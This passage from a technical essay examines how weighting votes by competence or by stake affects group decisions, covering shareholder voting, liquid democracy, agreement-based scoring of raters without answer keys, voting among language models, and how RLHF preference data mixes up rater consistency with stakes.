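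Bradley and Thompson simulate groups whose members differ in competence from question to question. In one version, every member is right 86% of the time on one of five questions, 70% on another, and 49%, 28% and 12% on the other three. On each question, a fifth of the group is at each level. Members who divide their votes in proportion to their log-odds of being right, ignoring questions on which they do worse than chance, cast three votes on their best question and two on their second best.

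| Group size | One vote per question | Multiple votes | Log-odds weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 86% | 92% |
| 15 | 47% | 95% | 99% |
| 105 | 40% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

These figures are the chances of getting a single question right. In the group of five, only two people vote on each question, and the one with three votes decides, so the group is as accurate as its best member. In the group of fifteen, the chance of getting all five questions right rises from about 2% to 79% under the multiple-vote rule, and to 96% under log-odds weights.

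Much of the gain comes from the two-fifths of the group who are usually wrong on each question and use their votes elsewhere. Log-odds weights do better still because they count those members' opinions as evidence for the other option. The gain would be smaller in a group whose weakest members did slightly better than chance. It also depends on members knowing their own strengths, since putting their votes on the wrong questions could make the group less accurate than it would be under simple majority. Bradley and Thompson cite research by the psychologists Kruger and Dunning in which the best performers tended to underestimate their ability and the worst to overestimate it, though perceived and actual ability were still related.

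Bradley and Thompson consider the objection that members who want the truth and know how competent they are should tell one another and adopt log-odds weights. They reply that if everybody knew everybody else's opinions and competence, people would defer to the better judges and hardly need to vote. In their view, people more often know which subjects they are best at than how they compare with others. That is enough to divide up one's own votes, but not to set weights for everyone in a group. The reply is convincing for a committee of specialists in different fields, but less helpful where a few people are better judges of every question, because an equal budget can't give them more votes overall.

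Another difficulty arises when members have different interests. Bradley and Thompson mention that people could then use extra votes to show how strongly they feel, but they don't discuss this further. A count of votes can't show whether someone put three votes on the barrier because they understand hydraulics or because they live by the river.

The result can depend on how people interpret their instructions. If everyone uses extra votes to show how much they know, the engineers might cast three votes each on the barrier and the residents one each. When interests are shared, the group is then right 92.7% of the time. If everyone uses extra votes to show how much they have at stake, the engineers might cast one vote each and the residents three, and accuracy drops to 64.8%. If the engineers vote by knowledge and the residents by stake, everyone casts three votes, and the rule becomes simple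 majority.

Ignoring intensity isn't always a good solution, as Azrieli and colleagues show with their three-person reform vote. But they prove that the group loses nothing by ignoring it when only two people vote and the rule treats them alike. A group could remove the ambiguity by asking members separately how sure they are and how much the decision matters to them, but members would again be tempted to exaggerate how much it matters.

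### Shareholders who use only some of their votes

Shareholders face a simpler version of this problem, because they usually hold unequal numbers of votes but share an interest in the company's value. If large shareholders aren't better informed than small ones, votes in proportion to shares seem likely to produce worse decisions. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and colleagues (2021) prove in *Voting in Shareholders Meetings* that this need not happen if shareholders can cast any fraction of their votes.

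They show that shareholders with a common goal can then always choose the option their combined evidence favors. Each shareholder casts a number of votes equal to c times the log-odds of their private evidence, where c is a constant that is the same for everyone. The votes then add up to c times the total log-odds, which is positive exactly when the combined evidence favors the proposal. Shareholders can hold any positive number of votes, because c can be small enough that even the smallest shareholder has enough votes to express their strongest evidence. The organizers don't need to know how competent anyone is.

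This also works for the flood barrier. Suppose each resident has 10 votes and each engineer has 1, in proportion to their stakes. If everyone has the same interest and the engineers cast their whole vote, the residents should cast only 0.18 votes each, because their log-odds are 18% of an engineer's. Two engineers who agree then outvote three residents by 2 to 0.55, and the group is right 92.7% of the time. If interests are independent, everyone does best by casting all their votes for their own side. The residents' majority then decides, and the group gets the full 3.0 units.

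Divisible votes can thus give the best available result in both cases without including p in anyone's weight. People's stake determines how many votes they may use, and they choose how many of those to use based on their competence. But the residents have to know whether their interests are shared, as they do when engineers announce their opinions before the vote.

They also need to agree on the constant, which Bouton and colleagues acknowledge is a challenge. If each resident instead treats 10 votes as the right number for someone who is correct 90% of the time, each will cast 1.8 votes. Everyone's votes are then proportional to stake times log-odds, which is the product rule, and the group's accuracy is again 87.7%.

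In practice, shareholders often can't split their votes. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and colleagues (2024), in *Voting Rights, Agenda Control and Information Aggregation*, describe a company with one shareholder who has three votes and two who have one each. A proposal is equally likely to be good or bad. Each shareholder independently gets a favorable signal 75% of the time if it is good, and an unfavorable signal 45% of the time if it is bad. If the large shareholder must cast all three votes together, that shareholder alone decides the outcome and is right 60% of the time. If the large shareholder can cast one vote and abstain with the other two, the company follows the majority of the three signals and is right 63.45% of the time.

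A better voting rule can still lead to a worse outcome if somebody controls what comes to a vote. In the same example, Bouton and colleagues add a manager who knows whether the proposal is good but wants it to pass either way, and who loses something if shareholders reject it. Bad proposals pass 57.5% of the time with divisible votes and 55% of the time without them. If the manager's loss from rejection is 1.25 times the gain from success, that difference changes what the manager does. With divisible votes, the manager puts every bad proposal to a vote. Without them, the manager holds back four in nine bad proposals, and the company reaches the right outcome 72% of the time. A town council that chooses which barrier designs residents may vote on could have a similar effect.

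### Delegating votes

People who can't judge a question could also give their votes to someone who can. Under liquid democracy, which the German Pirate Party has used, each person may vote directly or choose another voter as a delegate for that issue. In *Proportionality in Liquid Democracy and Representative Democracy*, Ade, Michelini and Vigiani (2022) argue that this system brings voting weights closer to stakes without anyone having to measure them in advance.

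In one example, citizens must decide whether a new airport should have one, two, three or four runways. Each citizen has one best option but may not know which it is. The more a citizen has at stake, the more effort they make and the more options they can rule out. Bob lives next to the site and knows he wants one runway. Alice lives across the city and has ruled out only the four-runway option. Dylan has nothing at stake and has ruled out nothing, while Charlie and Eve have each narrowed the choice to two options. Citizens delegate to whoever is most likely to support an option they consider acceptable, and prefer the better-informed person in a tie. Alice and Dylan therefore delegate to Bob, who ends up with three votes, while Charlie and Eve cast their own votes.

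Ade and colleagues prove that if everyone may delegate or vote, and all possible opinions are equally likely, a person with a higher stake always has more votes on average. Fixed representatives can't guarantee this. For example, no choice of representatives works with five options and three people whose stakes are 1, 2 and 3. If the second and third people are the representatives, the first delegates to the second in 52% of cases and to the third in 48%.

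The theorem guarantees only that people with higher stakes have more votes on average. Someone with three times another person's stake may have far less than three times the votes, so the option with the greater total benefit can still lose. The result also depends on the assumption that high stakes make people well informed, which Ade and colleagues acknowledge is controversial. Votes in their model go to people who know what they want, and without this assumption those people might not be the ones with high stakes.

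In the barrier example, the best-informed people have the least at stake. Residents who believed they shared the engineers' interest would delegate to them, moving votes away from the people with high stakes. That could still be a good outcome. If all three residents gave their votes to one engineer, the group would be right 90% of the time. Log-odds weights would do slightly better, at 92.7%, because they also use what the residents know. If interests were independent, delegating would give the residents no better than an even chance of getting the design they needed.

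### Weighing other people's claims before voting

All these proposals use the voting system to combine people's interests. Tanasoca (2025), in *Proportionality in its place*, considers leaving that task to the voters. Citizens would first make claims based partly on how the decision affects them. Each citizen would then act as an adjudicator, weighting every claim in proportion to how much the decision affects the person making it, and vote accordingly. Because voters would do the weighting themselves, their ballots could count equally.

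In the pub, 30 football fans have a stake of 5 each, and the other 60 customers slightly prefer golf, with a stake of 1 each. The claims total 150 for football and 60 for golf, so an adjudicator who weighs them correctly will vote for football. If all the fans vote for football, only 16 of the other customers need to vote as such adjudicators instead of for themselves for football to win 46 to 44. Nobody has to assign extra votes.

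This approach turns interest ballots into judgment ballots, because every voter now judges which option has the greater total benefit. Extra votes for people with higher stakes then lose their original justification. Every voter already considers the football fans' claims, so giving the fans five votes each would make sense only if they were better at weighing claims. If all 90 customers weighed the claims, and each independently reached the right answer 60% of the time, equal votes would select football about 97% of the time.

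But their errors may well not be independent, because people who don't care about football may all underestimate how much it matters to those who do. If the other 60 customers put each fan's stake at anything below 2, they will conclude that golf has the greater total benefit and outvote the fans. Stake-proportional votes would protect the fans from that mistake, as long as whoever sets the weights doesn't also underestimate the fans' stakes.

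## Raters scored by their agreement with one another

Weighting votes by competence requires an estimate of how often each person is right. This usually comes from comparing their past answers with the correct ones, but often nobody has the correct answers. A company pays people to label images because the images have no labels yet, and a committee may never learn whether its decisions were right. Statisticians can still estimate raters' competence from how often they agree with one another. This works well when all the raters are answering the same question. But if some have a different interest from the rest, the method scores them as incompetent and can count their votes for an option as votes against it.

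### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Accurate people who answer independently agree more often than people who guess. Suppose there are two options, and two raters have competences p₁ and p₂. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the share of questions on which they agree is

a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

which rearranges to

2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

Adding a third rater gives three equations with three unknowns, whereas two raters give only one equation with two unknowns. Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The left-hand sides are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.64, so p₁ is either 0.9 or 0.1. The other two competences are 0.8 and 0.7 in the first case, and 0.2 and 0.3 in the second. We can't tell from the ballots which case holds, because raters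 who are usually wrong can agree just as often as raters who are usually right.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method for larger groups. They were concerned with patient records, where entries may contain errors and the patient's true response is unavailable. With two options and one score per rater, the method has four steps:

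1. Guess the answer to each question, for example by taking the majority's answer.
2. Score each rater by how often they agree with the guesses.
3. Turn the scores into log-odds weights, and use these to recalculate how likely each answer is to be right.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the scores stop changing.

Let qⱼ be the probability that A is the right answer to question j. If A and B are equally likely beforehand, the log-odds of qⱼ in step 3 equal the weighted vote count, as they do for a panel whose members' competences are known.

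When step 2 is repeated, it gives partial credit. A rater who chose A on question j earns qⱼ, one who chose B earns 1 − qⱼ, and each rater's new p is their average credit over all the questions. Each round makes the observed ballots at least as probable as before, so the process settles on a solution, though not always the best one. Dawid and Skene's full version gives each rater a separate error rate for each true answer, which allows for raters like the physician who over-diagnoses.

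Baharad, Goldberger and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Condorcet*, apply this procedure to voting and call it Q. To choose between the two mirror-image solutions, they assume that a unanimous vote is more likely to be right than wrong. They tested Q on simulated voters whose competences were spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions and enough voters, Q was right 94% of the time, against about 69% for simple majority. Most of its errors came from trials in which it produced the mirror-image solution and got every question wrong.

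### Seven shop owners and three tenants

Suppose an organizer has to choose between two layouts for each of several hundred events on a town square, and asks ten neighbors which layout is better. Seven own shops and want whichever layout brings more people past their doors, while the other three are tenants who live above the square and want whichever brings fewer. Each neighbor is right 90% of the time about which layout is better for them, and their errors are independent. The organizer doesn't know about the conflict and assumes each question has one right answer.

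The organizer starts with the majority's answers, breaking ties with a coin toss. The majority favors the owners' layout for 93% of events. Each owner agrees with the majority 88% of the time and each tenant 17% of the time, which gives them weights of 1.98 and −1.62. After further rounds, the scores settle at 90% and 10%, and the weights at 2.20 and −2.20, so a tenant's vote for layout A counts as 2.20 votes for layout B.

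The owners' layout then wins 99.9% of the time. If each owner has a stake of 1 and each tenant a stake of 5, that layout is the wrong choice, because the tenants lose 15 units and the owners gain only 7. The table compares this with other ways of counting the same ballots. Net benefit is the average total gain to the ten people from the chosen layout compared with the other, and can't exceed 8 units.

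| Rule | Chance that the tenants' layout wins | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 6.7% | −6.9 |
| Log-odds weights based on agreement | 0.1% | −8.0 |
| The same, with negative weights set to zero | 0.3% | −8.0 |
| Stake-proportional weights | 81.1% | 5.0 |
| Groups modeled separately, then weighted by stake | 97.2% | 7.6 |

The method uses the information in the ballots very efficiently, but it mistakenly treats the owners' answer as everyone's. An organizer who knew about the conflict and the stakes could reach the best result 99.9% of the time by always choosing the layout that the method rejects.

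More ballots wouldn't correct that mistake. Suppose the three tenants wanted the same thing as the owners but misread the form and marked the worse layout. Their ballots would show the same pattern, and a weight of −2.20 would be the right correction. A solution in which the tenants are right 90% of the time and the owners 10% fits the ballots equally well. The unanimity assumption rules it out only because there are more owners than tenants. With five of each, the assumption would favor neither solution.

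The harm this does depends on the stakes. If all ten people had a stake of 1, the owners' layout would be better for the group by 4 units. The agreement-based weights would then choose it more reliably than equal votes, because the tenants' ballots are good evidence of what the owners don't want. Once each tenant's stake is more than 2⅓ times an owner's, the weights favor the layout with the lower total benefit.

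The tenants lose voting weight even if their interests conflict with the owners' on only some events. If they conflict on one event in five, each tenant appears to be right about 74% of the time and has a weight of 1.05, less than half an owner's. If they conflict on half the events, the tenants appear to be guessing and have no weight.

### Cut-offs, separate groups and known answers

Setting negative weights to zero stops the tenants' ballots on the square from helping the owners, but the owners then decide alone, and their majority picks their own layout 99.7% of the time. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) do something similar when they combine answers from several language models, assuming that any model that does worse than guessing can be left out.

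Without a cut-off, the tenants couldn't protect themselves by always voting for the layout they didn't want. The method would soon score them as 90% accurate and give them positive weights, so their ballots would again support the owners' layout. They could gain only by switching their votes on a few important events before the method adjusted their scores.

Modeling the groups separately works much better. The organizer can identify the two groups from the ballots, because two owners or two tenants agree on 82% of events, while an owner and a tenant agree on only 18%. The organizer can then apply the method within each group to estimate what that group needs, and weight the groups by their total stakes, as in the tariff vote. The tenants' majority is right about their interest 97.2% of the time, and their 15 units outweigh the owners' 7. An organizer who also notices that the two groups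 nearly always want opposite things can use all ten ballots as evidence about both, which raises the accuracy to 99.9%.

This repair requires a separate right answer for each group. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) points out that Dawid and Skene's method is designed to find a single true answer, and that extensions with several subgroups of raters still assume one. Such an extension would detect that the tenants have something in common but treat it as a shared tendency to be wrong. Separate answers are also not enough unless votes are weighted by stake. If the organizer estimated each group's interest perfectly but gave everyone one vote, the owners would win seven to three.

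The organizer could instead score people only on questions with known answers, such as which of two past layouts drew the larger crowd. If owners and tenants judge crowds equally well, they all score 90% and get equal weights. The tenants' ballots then count for the layout they want, but that layout wins only 6.7% of the time, the same as when each person has one vote. Weighting the votes by stake as well raises this to 81.1%.

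Test questions have to be ones that everyone should answer the same way. If the organizer asked which layout was better and counted the one with the highest sales as "correct", the tenants would score 10% again. A score on crowd sizes, like the engineers' record on technical questions, also doesn't show how well people judge their own needs.

### Mulligan's plural voting proposal

Mulligan, in *Plural Voting for the Twenty-first Century*, proposes using Q to weight votes in national elections. Electoral authorities would keep a confidential record of each citizen's votes in every election. After each election, they would run Q on the record to update everyone's estimated competence, then count the votes with log-odds weights. This avoids having to decide what belongs in a voting examination, or whether education is a good proxy for competence.

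The measurement is based on the idea that a lopsided result is more likely to be correct than a close one. Smith's vote is some evidence against Smith's judgment if 120 million other people all voted for the other candidate, but almost none if Smith's candidate lost by a single vote.

Mulligan illustrates Q with seven voters whose competences are 0.25, 0.25, 0.50, 0.50, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.90. In a simulation of 11 elections, simple majority chose the correct option in six. Q's estimates were all within 0.13 of the true competences, and weighted voting based on them chose the correct option in all 11. The seventh voter was right in every election, which has a 31% chance of happening when a voter's competence is 0.90. Q therefore estimated this voter's competence at 0.99 and assigned a weight of 4.60, instead of the 2.20 that corresponds to 0.90. That weight was nearly as large as the sum of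 the absolute values of the other six.

Three of the seven estimated weights are negative. This conflicts with Mulligan's suggestion that the system can match Mill's plural voting if the least able voter's weight is set to 1 and the others are scaled in proportion. Multiplying by a positive number would leave these three weights negative, and multiplying by a negative number would reverse everyone's vote. Adding a large enough constant to every weight would make them all positive, but they would no longer be log-odds weights and could produce a different winner.

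Mulligan's argument applies to groups whose members share an objective, which could be as general as establishing justice. Mulligan says it is an open question how far politics meets this condition. The condition is a reasonable one for using log-odds weights, but Q provides no way to check whether it holds. Q's only assumption about competence is that a unanimous vote is more likely to be right than wrong. The shop owners and tenants satisfy that assumption, and Q still gives the tenants negative weights.

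The same problem affects an advantage Mulligan claims for the system, that it would test whether citizens are roughly equal in competence. On the square, all ten people are equally competent about their own interests, yet Q would assign them competences of 0.9 and 0.1. Mulligan also expects the least competent citizens to be disproportionately poor and from racial minorities, and sees this as a reason to spend more public money on them. Some of those citizens might get low scores because they need different policies from the majority. They would have no way to find out, because Mulligan would keep the scores secret to avoid offensive comparisons between citizens.

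Baharad and colleagues also assume that voters share an interest in finding the truth. They still suggest using Q in parliaments and in elections where voters approve or reject each candidate, though they acknowledge that negative weights would face political and cultural difficulties there. Negative weights have a more basic problem when votes express preferences, because they treat a person's vote for one option as evidence for the option that person opposes.

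Mulligan doesn't claim that the system would do better than equal votes in practice, and thinks only real trials could settle the question. But a trial would need a measure of success other than agreement with the weighted majority, such as whether people in every group became better off.

### Votes among language models

Language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, are a good way to test agreement-based weights on questions with one right answer. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) asked nine small models 1,560 questions on subjects including law, science and arithmetic. They repeatedly split the questions in half, estimated each model's accuracy from agreement on one half, and tested the weights on the other. They made the estimates without an answer key, using a version of Dawid and Skene's method that gives each model one score.

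| Method | One answer per model | Distribution of eight answers per model |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 63.0% | 71.4% |
| Log-odds weights based on agreement | 72.3% | 76.9% |
| Log-odds weights based on known answers | 73.0% | 76.2% |

The best single model was right 75.0% of the time. Weights based on agreement did about as well as weights based on known answers, and the small differences were not statistically significant once Rozza and colleagues accounted for the variability of fitting the weights. Most of the gain over the best single model came from arithmetic, where that model was relatively weak.

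With four options, a model with accuracy p gets a weight of ln(3p/(1 − p)), which is zero at p = 0.25, the accuracy of random guessing. The method estimated the weakest model's accuracy at 23%, giving it a weight of about −0.11. The negative weight isn't unfair to the model, because it has no stake in the answer.

Even on these questions, the method could settle on the wrong solution. With one answer per model, starting every accuracy estimate at 0.6 produced the 72.3% in the table. Starting at 0.3 produced a solution that gave the strongest models negative weights and was right only about 8% to 9% of the time. This second solution made the observed answers more probable than the first did, so a researcher with no answer key who chose the best fit would have chosen the wrong weights.

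In a related test with three models at a time, some versions of the method failed in a similar way. Rozza and colleagues could detect most of these failures by checking how often the weighted result matched the models' most common answer. This check wouldn't reveal the conflict on the square, where the weighted result matches the simple majority about 93% of the time.

The models' errors were also correlated. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer at least ten percentage points more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The method gave its answers an average confidence of 99.1%, but only 76.9% of them were right. The weights can therefore help choose an answer even if they make it seem far more certain than it is.

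Stronger models leave less room for improvement. Ai and colleagues combined four models on a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Simple majority was right 89.3% of the time, and log-odds weights estimated without an answer key raised this to 90.4%. The best single model was right 91.0% of the time, but identifying it would have required the answers. Accuracy rose more, from 17.2% to 24.8%, on questions where at least two models chose the same wrong option.

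### Raters who disagree about hate speech

Many rating tasks lack the single right answer that exam questions have. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied 20,148 online posts, each labeled by three paid raters as hate speech, offensive or normal. The raters disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 posts used for training. Among the disputed posts in a separate test set, 42.6% were labeled hate speech by some raters and offensive by the rest.

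Carelessness probably doesn't explain most of these disagreements. Raters had highlighted the words that justified their labels. In 58.2% of the pairs who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or offensive, more than half of the words highlighted by either rater were highlighted by both. Some of these pairs highlighted exactly the same words. This suggests that they noticed the same things but drew the line in different places. Muhumuza and colleagues caution that with three raters per post and no information about their backgrounds, they can't separate cultural from individual differences, or rule out noise altogether.

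Dawid and Skene's full method would treat a rater with a low threshold for hate speech as someone who often reports hate speech when the true label is "offensive". It would give less weight to that rater's reports of hate speech and more to their reports that a post is merely offensive. This correction is sensible if the majority's threshold is right, but if the threshold is in dispute, it reinterprets the minority's labels by the majority's standard and removes the disagreement from the result.

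Muhumuza and colleagues also tested whether computer models trained on these labels could preserve the disagreement. One model learned from the majority's labels, another from the proportion of raters who chose each label, and a third had a separate component for each of 106 raters.

| Training method | Accuracy on undisputed posts | Accuracy on disputed posts |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% |
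| Proportions of raters | 80.2% | 57.7% |
| Separate component for each rater | 82.6% | 54.5% |

Accuracy on disputed posts is a questionable measure of success here, because it requires choosing one label as correct. A model that accurately predicted a minority's view would be marked wrong. All three models' predictions matched a minority label about 30% of the time.

The third model resembles the plan to model the owners and tenants separately, but it averages its 106 components equally. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that this can obscure minority views that individual components have learned. The model was still less confident than the one trained on majority labels. When the models were wrong about posts on the border between hateful and offensive, its average confidence was 50%, compared with 71% for the majority-label model.

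Another approach keeps a group's objections in the final result. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) derives rules that predict which material different demographic groups consider unsafe. Most groups had rules identifying material that they considered unsafe but the majority considered safe. The study suggests adding the distinctive rules of underrepresented groups to the majority's. Because these rules can only make material more likely to count as unsafe, each group could raise an objection but not overrule anyone else's. That protects a group with a lot to lose from harmful material, but gives the same protection to a group that would only be mildly annoyed, and none to people who would suffer if useful material were blocked.

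## Preference comparisons used to train language models

People usually find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Chatbot developers therefore show raters two answers to the same question and ask which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they use these choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score, and then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that score higher. The scores combine many people's choices, so RLHF is also a way of counting votes.

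### From choices to scores

The usual link between choices and scores is the logistic choice model, also called the Bradley–Terry model. Let uᵢ(A) and uᵢ(B) be the values of two answers to rater i. The probability that the rater chooses A is

P(i chooses A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (uᵢ(A) − uᵢ(B))))

where β is the rater's consistency. A rater with a β of 0 chooses at random, and one with a very high β almost always picks the better answer. For any β above 0, mistakes become rarer as the difference in value grows.

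*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard version, in which all raters share one set of values and one β. Developers take a trained language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible given its scores. Only differences between scores matter, because adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

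Suppose 100 people compare answers A and B, and 62 choose A. If the reward model can give each answer any score, the best fit scores A above B by ln(62/38), or 0.49. With two answers, the higher score always goes to the majority's choice. With more answers, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, the scores rank answers by how often people prefer them to a randomly drawn rival, a voting rule called the Borda count. Many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair, so a 62–38 split counts the same as 99–1.

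### Why consistency and stakes look alike

If a rater has a stake of s in the choice between two answers, the logistic model makes their chance of choosing correctly p = 1/(1 + exp(−βs)), which gives

ln(p/(1 − p)) = βs

The log-odds weight is therefore consistency (β) times stake. If everyone has the same β, log-odds weights are proportional to stakes, so the two kinds of weight coincide, but for different reasons. On a shared question, the log-odds rule gives more weight to people with large stakes because they notice the difference between the options more reliably, while the stake rule does so because they have more to gain or lose.

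Equal consistency is a strong assumption. In the flood barrier example, each engineer has a stake of 1 and is right 90% of the time, so β is 2.20. Each resident has a stake of 10 and is right 60% of the time, so β is 0.041. Anyone who assumed they were equally consistent would infer from their choices that an engineer has 5.4 times as much at stake as a resident, when the engineer actually has a tenth as much.

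The choices themselves can't correct this mistake. One rater below has twice the stake and the other has twice the consistency.

| β | Stake | Log-odds | Chance of choosing correctly | Expected gain from following the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% | 1.52 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 88% | 0.76 |

However many times they made this choice, their records would look the same. Yet in the private-interest model, one deserves twice the weight of the other. The best weight there is s(2p − 1), and putting the logistic formula for p into it gives

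s · tanh(βs/2)

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, rises from 0 toward 1 as βs grows. Suppose four raters with a stake of 2 and a β of 1 choose A, and six with a stake of 1 and a β of 2 choose B. B wins under equal votes by 6 to 4 and under log-odds weights by 12 to 8. The expected gains favor A by 6.1 to 4.6.

This formula also differs from stake-proportional weighting when everyone has the same β. For example, if β is 1 and three people with a stake of 0.8 each disagree with one person with a stake of 2, stake-proportional weights favor the three by 2.4 to 2. The best weights favor the one person by 1.52 to 0.91, because people with less at stake also choose less reliably. Doubling the stake roughly quadruples the best weight when βs is small. When βs is large, mistakes are rare and the weight is close to the stake itself.

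### Methods that estimate each rater's consistency

Some early work on raters with different values of β, such as *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023), assumed that developers know these values in advance. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) added a procedure for estimating them. Newer methods learn each rater's β together with the reward scores.

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, multiply the difference between two scores by a scale that depends on facts about the rater, such as age. They interpret a high scale as a sign of rationality or expertise. But all raters in the model share the same scores, so a rater who cared twice as much about every choice would get the same scale as one who was twice as consistent. The researchers note that the data can't separate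 the scale from the score differences unless part of the scale is fixed in advance. Fixing it makes the estimates unique but doesn't show whether a rater's high scale comes from expertise or a large stake.

With a shared reward, these methods amount to the log-odds rule, because a rater with twice the scale has twice the influence on which answer appears better. This weighting is right for a question about medication doses, where careful raters should count for more, but on a question of taste or interest it can give people extra weight for being decisive.

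*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) allows a rater's scale to be negative. A negative scale, like a negative weight based on agreement, could mean either that the rater is usually wrong or that the rater wants something else. Reversing the sign of every score and every scale fits the raters' choices equally well, but a chatbot trained on the reversed scores would pursue the opposite goal.

Annotators' reliability is also hard to estimate when they compare two answers. *REALM* (2026) learns one expertise value for each annotator without known answers. On tasks with more than two options, its estimates for annotators whose true value was 0.9 ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. On one two-option task, its estimate for the reliable annotator was 0.28.

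A related problem arises when raters give scores instead of choosing between answers. *PEBS* (2026) estimates a separate correction for each rater, because pooling raters mixes up differences in how they use the scale with differences in the quality of the answers. Someone who gives only ones and tens may just like extreme numbers. But if that person has more at stake, putting everyone on the same scale removes the information needed to calculate total benefit.

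### Evidence that could separate them

Questions with known answers can help if the developers also know how much each answer is worth to the raters. Suppose the two raters in the table each answer 100 questions on which the right answer is worth 1 unit to them. The rater with a β of 1 should get about 73 right, and the rater with a β of 2 about 88. Both raters have log-odds of 2 on the original choice, so dividing by β gives stakes of 2 and 1.

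The calculation assumes that people are as consistent on the test as on the choice that matters. Some choices may look random because the options are hard to compare, even when one is much better. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) tests models that allow for this, but finds that differences between people explain departures from simpler models well. For RLHF, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies β between comparisons according to how reliable the feedback is likely to be. That seems sensible for long medical answers, because a patient may find two of them hard to compare even with a great deal at stake.

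Repeating a question isn't enough to separate a rater's consistency from their stake. The two raters in the table would each give the same answer twice 79% of the time. Repetition can show which questions matter most to a given rater, but comparing raters still requires at least one question on which their stakes are known.

Repeating a question is more useful for finding out why a vote is divided. If everyone wavers and picks A 62% of the time, people will repeat their answers only 53% of the time. If 62% firmly prefer A and 38% firmly prefer B, almost everyone will repeat their answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that some choices may not express any underlying preference, and that the field lacks tools for identifying them.

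Response times can also indicate how strong a preference is, because people often choose faster when they have a stronger preference. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses them to learn rewards from fewer comparisons. Since some people are quick regardless of preference, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, suggest comparing response times within groups of similar choices, such as those made by the same rater. In simulations, their method matched standard training while using 61% to 83% of the data. It can show that a rater cares more about one question than another, but not that they care more than another rater does.

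To measure what people have at stake, developers need evidence from outside the comparisons, such as how many users have a medical condition and what a bad answer would do to them. *The Axiom of Consent* points out that a computed reward may be an engineering signal rather than a measure of anybody's welfare. So if a reward model's scores differ by 2 for one pair of answers and by 1 for another, that doesn't show that anyone has twice as much at stake in the first pair.

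### How far training departs from total benefit

Standard training gives every comparison one vote, but people with larger stakes still have somewhat more influence because they make fewer mistakes. If someone gains d from answer A, their choices favor A by an average margin of tanh(βd/2) votes. For small d this is close to βd/2, so the choices of people who often make mistakes add up roughly in proportion to their benefits. Once people choose almost without error, the margin is near its maximum of one vote, and a larger stake adds almost no influence.

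*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which 70% of users gain 1 unit from an option and the other 30% lose more than 1 unit. The table shows the effect of increasing that loss, with β = 1.

| Loss to each person in the minority | Share of choices for the option | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.2% | 0.4 |
| 3 | 52.6% | −0.2 |
| 10 | 51.2% | −2.3 |
| 100 | 51.2% | −29.3 |

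The option the majority prefers always gets the higher score, however much the minority loses. Aouad and colleagues say that standard training discounts people who "care most strongly (or have the most informed opinion)". The phrase reflects the model, which does not separate the two. They conclude that standard training ignores such people in the limit. That overstates the problem, because the minority still casts 30% of the votes, so its influence stops growing but does not disappear.

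Aouad and colleagues propose fitting scores so that they agree with as many choices as possible, ignoring how confident the fit is. They prove that this ranks answers by average benefit if people's values are spread symmetrically around the average. With simulated users, the method reduced disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12% to 8%. It doesn't help in the example above, because values there are far from symmetric and 51% of choices favor the wrong option.

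Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how bad the loss can be. Like Flanigan and colleagues, they measure it by distortion, which is 1 when nothing is lost. Every user's values lie between 0 and 1, everyone has the same β, and each person makes one comparison. With enough possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

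even with unlimited raters.

| β | Accuracy of a rater with the largest possible stake | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 |

More consistent raters make the guarantee worse, because their mistakes no longer reveal how much they care.

The proof uses a small group that values one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0. Everyone else slightly prefers all the other answers to the special one. Suppose β is 5, the group contains 20% of users, and the others value each ordinary answer at 0.1. Every pair of answers then splits the vote almost exactly in half, so a developer can't tell from the comparisons which answer is special. The special answer provides an average benefit of 0.20, and each of the others provides 0.08. If there are many answers, the developer will probably pick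 an ordinary one and lose about 60% of the possible benefit.

Asking each person for two comparisons could reveal the special answer. If people compare it with two others and make independent mistakes, 31% choose it both times, while an ordinary answer wins both of its comparisons about 25% of the time. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater can be enough to identify the types of people in a population, under certain conditions on their preferences. One comparison per person can't distinguish a population that is entirely indifferent from one split into two equal groups with strong opposing preferences.

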